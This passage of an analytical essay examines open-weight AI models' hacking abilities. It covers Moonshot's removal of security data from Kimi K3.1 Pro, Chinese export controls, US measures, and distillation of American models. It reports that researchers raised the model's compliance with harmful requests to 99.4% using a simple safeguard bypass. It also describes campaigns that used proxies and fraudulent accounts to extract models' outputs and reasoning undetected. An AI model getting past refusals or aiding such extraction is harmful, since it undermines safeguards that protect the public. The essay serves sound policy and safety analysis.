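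It then compared the released model with a version trained on the full data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the usual protections against attack switched on. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin also reports Moonshot's scores for two other open models.

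| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained on the full data | 90.5% |

Removing the security material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. That is a real setback for an attacker, but a small one next to the model's overall improvement. K3.1 Pro still gained 48 percentage points on K3, compared with the 57 it would have gained with the full data, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

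These percentages probably overstate what K3 could do on harder targets. It ran code of its choice in a third of Moonshot's tasks but in none of the 41 Chrome tasks from UK AISI and CAISI, so Moonshot's tasks may be easier, or the hints may help a lot.

Someone with enough computing power could also train K3.1 Pro on security material again. That would be expensive for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and few attackers would bother while other open models are just as good. By Moonshot's own count, V4.1-Flash already did better, and Barry ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index. A hacker can therefore get around one developer's restraint the same way as a hosted model's refusal, by using a competitor's model.

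#### The aim behind the removal

Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It argued that K3.1 Pro met this standard because the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The company also said that open models help defenders, such as people who maintain old software that nobody has checked for years, and that cyber capabilities should spread gradually.

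This is more than most developers of open-weight models have promised, but it is a weak limit. The frontier keeps advancing, so the rule only delays the release of an ability. The rule also compares K3.1 Pro with closed models, many of which have classifiers that block the most dangerous requests. An attacker who can't get a working exploit from Claude gains something new when an open model will write one, even if Claude has had the ability for three months. For misuse, the better comparison is with what people can already get without safeguards. By that standard, K3.1 Pro may still have added little, but only because DeepSeek and Z.AI had already published similar models.

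Outsiders can't easily check the effect of the removal, because they would need the version that Moonshot trained on the full data. They could run the released model on ExploitBench and compare it with K3 and GLM-5.3, but no such result seems to have appeared by early December. FAR.AI has tested the model's refusals. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that it complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% once they used a simple bypass. K3.1 Pro is therefore a near-frontier model with weak refusals, and any protection against its use for hacking comes mainly from the missing data.

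### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government could do far more than any one company to cut off the supply of these models. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list, prohibiting the export of 14 and restricting the other 26. The prohibited technologies include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws.

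AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports the two exceptions that matter most for open-weight models: the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The draft also excludes API access, although it covers deploying restricted models abroad.

The first exception means that the controls would not apply to models people have already downloaded, which China could not recall. Its effect on new models is less clear, because a model is not public until its developer releases it, and that release might need a licence. The promise of simplified licensing suggests that the government expects open releases to continue, while keeping the ability to block particular ones.

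Much would also depend on how officials interpret the ban on malware technology. It would hardly affect general models if it covers only tools built to create malware, but if it covers any model that can write working attacks, Z.AI might have needed permission for GLM-5.3. In that case, Moonshot's removal of security data would look like a sensible precaution, though the company must have planned it before the draft came out.

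The second exception would let Chinese companies sell hosted access to models whose weights they couldn't publish. A restriction with this exception would not have stopped the hacker in Zhuhai, who used DeepSeek's own API. It would mainly affect people who want to self-host a model or remove its refusals, and foreign companies that sell access to Chinese models.

The controls were still a draft open for public comment in late October. But companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

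Uren expects Beijing to go further eventually. He doubts that a government so concerned with control will long let companies publish ever more powerful models with removable safeguards, and he suspects that the "golden age" of open models is ending. K3.1 Pro came out about three months after he wrote this. His reasoning is plausible, but China also has strong reasons to keep allowing open releases, since its models are popular abroad partly because they are open.

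### American measures

The main American threat against Chinese AI companies is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but that the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and further listings would be "on the table".

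As of late November, the Commerce Department does not appear to have added DeepSeek or Moonshot to its Entity List. Its latest additions were seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that it suspects might divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

A listing would not stop DeepSeek from publishing models. Z.AI is already listed and has still released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two of the strongest open models for hacking. The list restricts what a company can buy, so any effect on its models comes later, when the company runs short of chips.

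Rules on computing power may therefore matter more. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that uses licence requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. These companies had been able to use Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. People familiar with Moonshot's plans said that if it lost that access entirely, its usual six months between major releases could become a year or more.

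The House committees want the United States to publish competitive open models of its own. They also recommend tracking where Chinese models are used and punishing companies that copy American ones, but none of their five headings is for a ban on open weights. A strong American open model could reduce the use of Chinese ones without reducing the supply available to misusers. Premise 4 requires only that somebody, in any country, keeps publishing such models. American companies currently provide a weaker fallback, since Amazon Ergo was nearly six months behind the frontier in early December.

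The committees also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool from China with a DeepSeek model. The committees call the case an early warning. Scott Alexander had predicted that governments would ban open models after the first serious damage. The break-ins did not lead to an American ban in the following weeks, although a more destructive attack still might.

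### The industry letter and Anthropic's statement

Much of the technology industry would oppose any American ban. In July 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Intel, Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face and more than a hundred other companies supported open-weight AI in a public letter. One argument for this position, summarised by Astral Codex Ten, is that criminals will get open models whatever the law says, so honest people should have them for defence. This is similar to the substitution argument, but it is used against restrictions on open models rather than safeguards on hosted ones.

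Many of the signatories benefit from open models. Nvidia and Intel sell the chips that run them, and Hugging Face distributes them. OpenAI's support is more surprising because open models compete with its hosted ones, though it has also released gpt-oss. Uren cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. The source doesn't name the companies in the passage Uren cites, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's private position differs from its public one.

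Anthropic did not sign, but in a separate statement it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander calls this ambiguous, because people in the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year and Anthropic didn't say what should happen then. Within weeks, Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's tests had found it almost as good as Mythos at producing attacks. Read literally, Anthropic's position would now exclude open models that are very good at writing and checking code, which are among the most popular kinds.

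Neither the letter nor the statement is legally binding. Alexander could not find any organisation openly leading a campaign for a ban, and he describes most AI safety groups as quietly neutral.

### How much Chinese models depend on American ones

Premise 4 is that open models will remain available whatever the developers of hosted models do. This would be wrong if Chinese companies need hosted American models to build their own, for example through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Distillation is legal and common when the more capable model's owner agrees, but American companies forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

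In July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model in this way to build K3. He said the company had a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models and switched between ways of accessing them to avoid detection. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The House committees write that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs.

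Google Threat Intelligence Group found one such campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts intended to extract Gemini's full reasoning, apparently to copy its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google detected the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning. It attributes such attempts to companies and researchers around the world, and did not name a Chinese developer.

There is fairly good evidence that Chinese companies collected outputs from American models, but much less evidence of how far their own models depend on those outputs. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. His view carries some weight because OpenAI would benefit if people believed the opposite. Nathan Lambert also thinks that people overstate distillation's effect, and that it is shrinking as training methods change.

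#### Whether classifiers limit what a copy can learn

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that safeguards on hosted models may have limited K3's hacking ability. K3 did well on general tests but scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, K3 could have learned to program like Claude without learning to hack like it. Those answers would have included plenty of ordinary code but few advanced attacks, because Anthropic's classifiers block requests for them.

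If this is right, a classifier can prevent harm even when every misuser it stops switches to an open model, because the classifier also makes that open model worse. In the formula for harm prevented, it would lower o as well as raise s.

Later models suggest that any such effect was short-lived. GLM-5.3 scored above 50% on ExploitBench within about two months of K3's release. Moonshot found that K3.1 Pro's hacking ability grew with further training and came partly from the company's own security tasks, which it could run without Claude. A model can learn to write exploits by trial and error, since a program can check whether an exploit works. Blocking hosted models' answers may therefore delay this kind of ability by a few months. It might work better for biology, where checking an answer can require a laboratory, but nobody seems to have tested that.

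#### Signs of a longer lag

By November, measures against distillation seemed to be slowing at least one Chinese company. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. An anonymous source familiar with the matter told Reuters (republished in The Business Times) that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay, and that the new rule on computing power could push the release into 2027. Z.AI did not comment. The company did release GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs like much larger ones, so it had other ways to make progress.

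Longer intervals between releases can increase the lag substantially. Suppose each of a company's new models is two months behind the frontier when it comes out, as K3.1 Pro roughly was. If the company releases a model every six months, the gap grows from two months to eight between releases and averages five. If it releases one every twelve months, the gap grows to fourteen months and averages eight. Several companies publish models at different times, so the overall lag would grow this much only if all of them slowed down.

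Identity checks, bans on suspicious accounts and action against proxy services can therefore be useful even if they stop few criminals directly, because they also make it harder for competitors to collect training data. The substitution argument omits this effect because it is based on the assumption that hosted developers can't influence open models. The size of the effect depends on how much distillation contributes to those models, and on whether Chinese companies can keep buying access through the grey market.

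### Companies that use each other as the baseline

Developers' own policies make further releases of weakly guarded models more likely. OpenAI's safety framework lets the company lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy also allows for arguments about marginal risk. Developers of open models use similar reasoning. Moonshot justified K3.1 Pro by comparing it with closed models, and OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because Chinese open models were already about as capable in biology.

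An invented example shows how these policies could interact:

1. In January, a company launches a hosted model that can write working exploits, with classifiers that block most such requests.
2. In April, another company publishes an open model with the same ability. It says, correctly, that it has not extended the frontier.
3. In May, the first company relaxes its classifiers because anyone can now download the ability.

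Both companies have followed a rule that sounds responsible, yet in four months an ability has gone from well guarded to freely available. The same can then happen with the next ability, and each company can justify its conduct by pointing to the other's.

The conditions in the American policies make this harder, but they leave gaps. For example, Anthropic's promise to maintain its classifiers whatever its competitors do covers chemical and biological weapons but not hacking. Moonshot's rule has no similar obstacle, since it permits an open model with almost any ability that closed models have had for long enough.

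Such clauses have a reasonable defence. A company that is alone in keeping strict safeguards may lose customers and block defenders, as happened to Hugging Face during its investigation, while misusers go elsewhere. If a policy made no allowance for competitors, the company might eventually abandon it. A written clause at least requires the company to state its reasons, and OpenAI's also requires a public announcement.

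This defence works well for phishing emails but badly for complete break-ins, where open models only partly match hosted ones. If distillation contributes to open models' abilities, a company that relaxed its classifiers too early might supply the training data those models still lack.

One solution is a fixed baseline that a competitor's release can't change, such as the online resources available in 2023, which Anthropic once used for biological weapons. But a fixed baseline becomes outdated, and after a few years a company using one could have to withhold information that anyone can get from a free model on a laptop.
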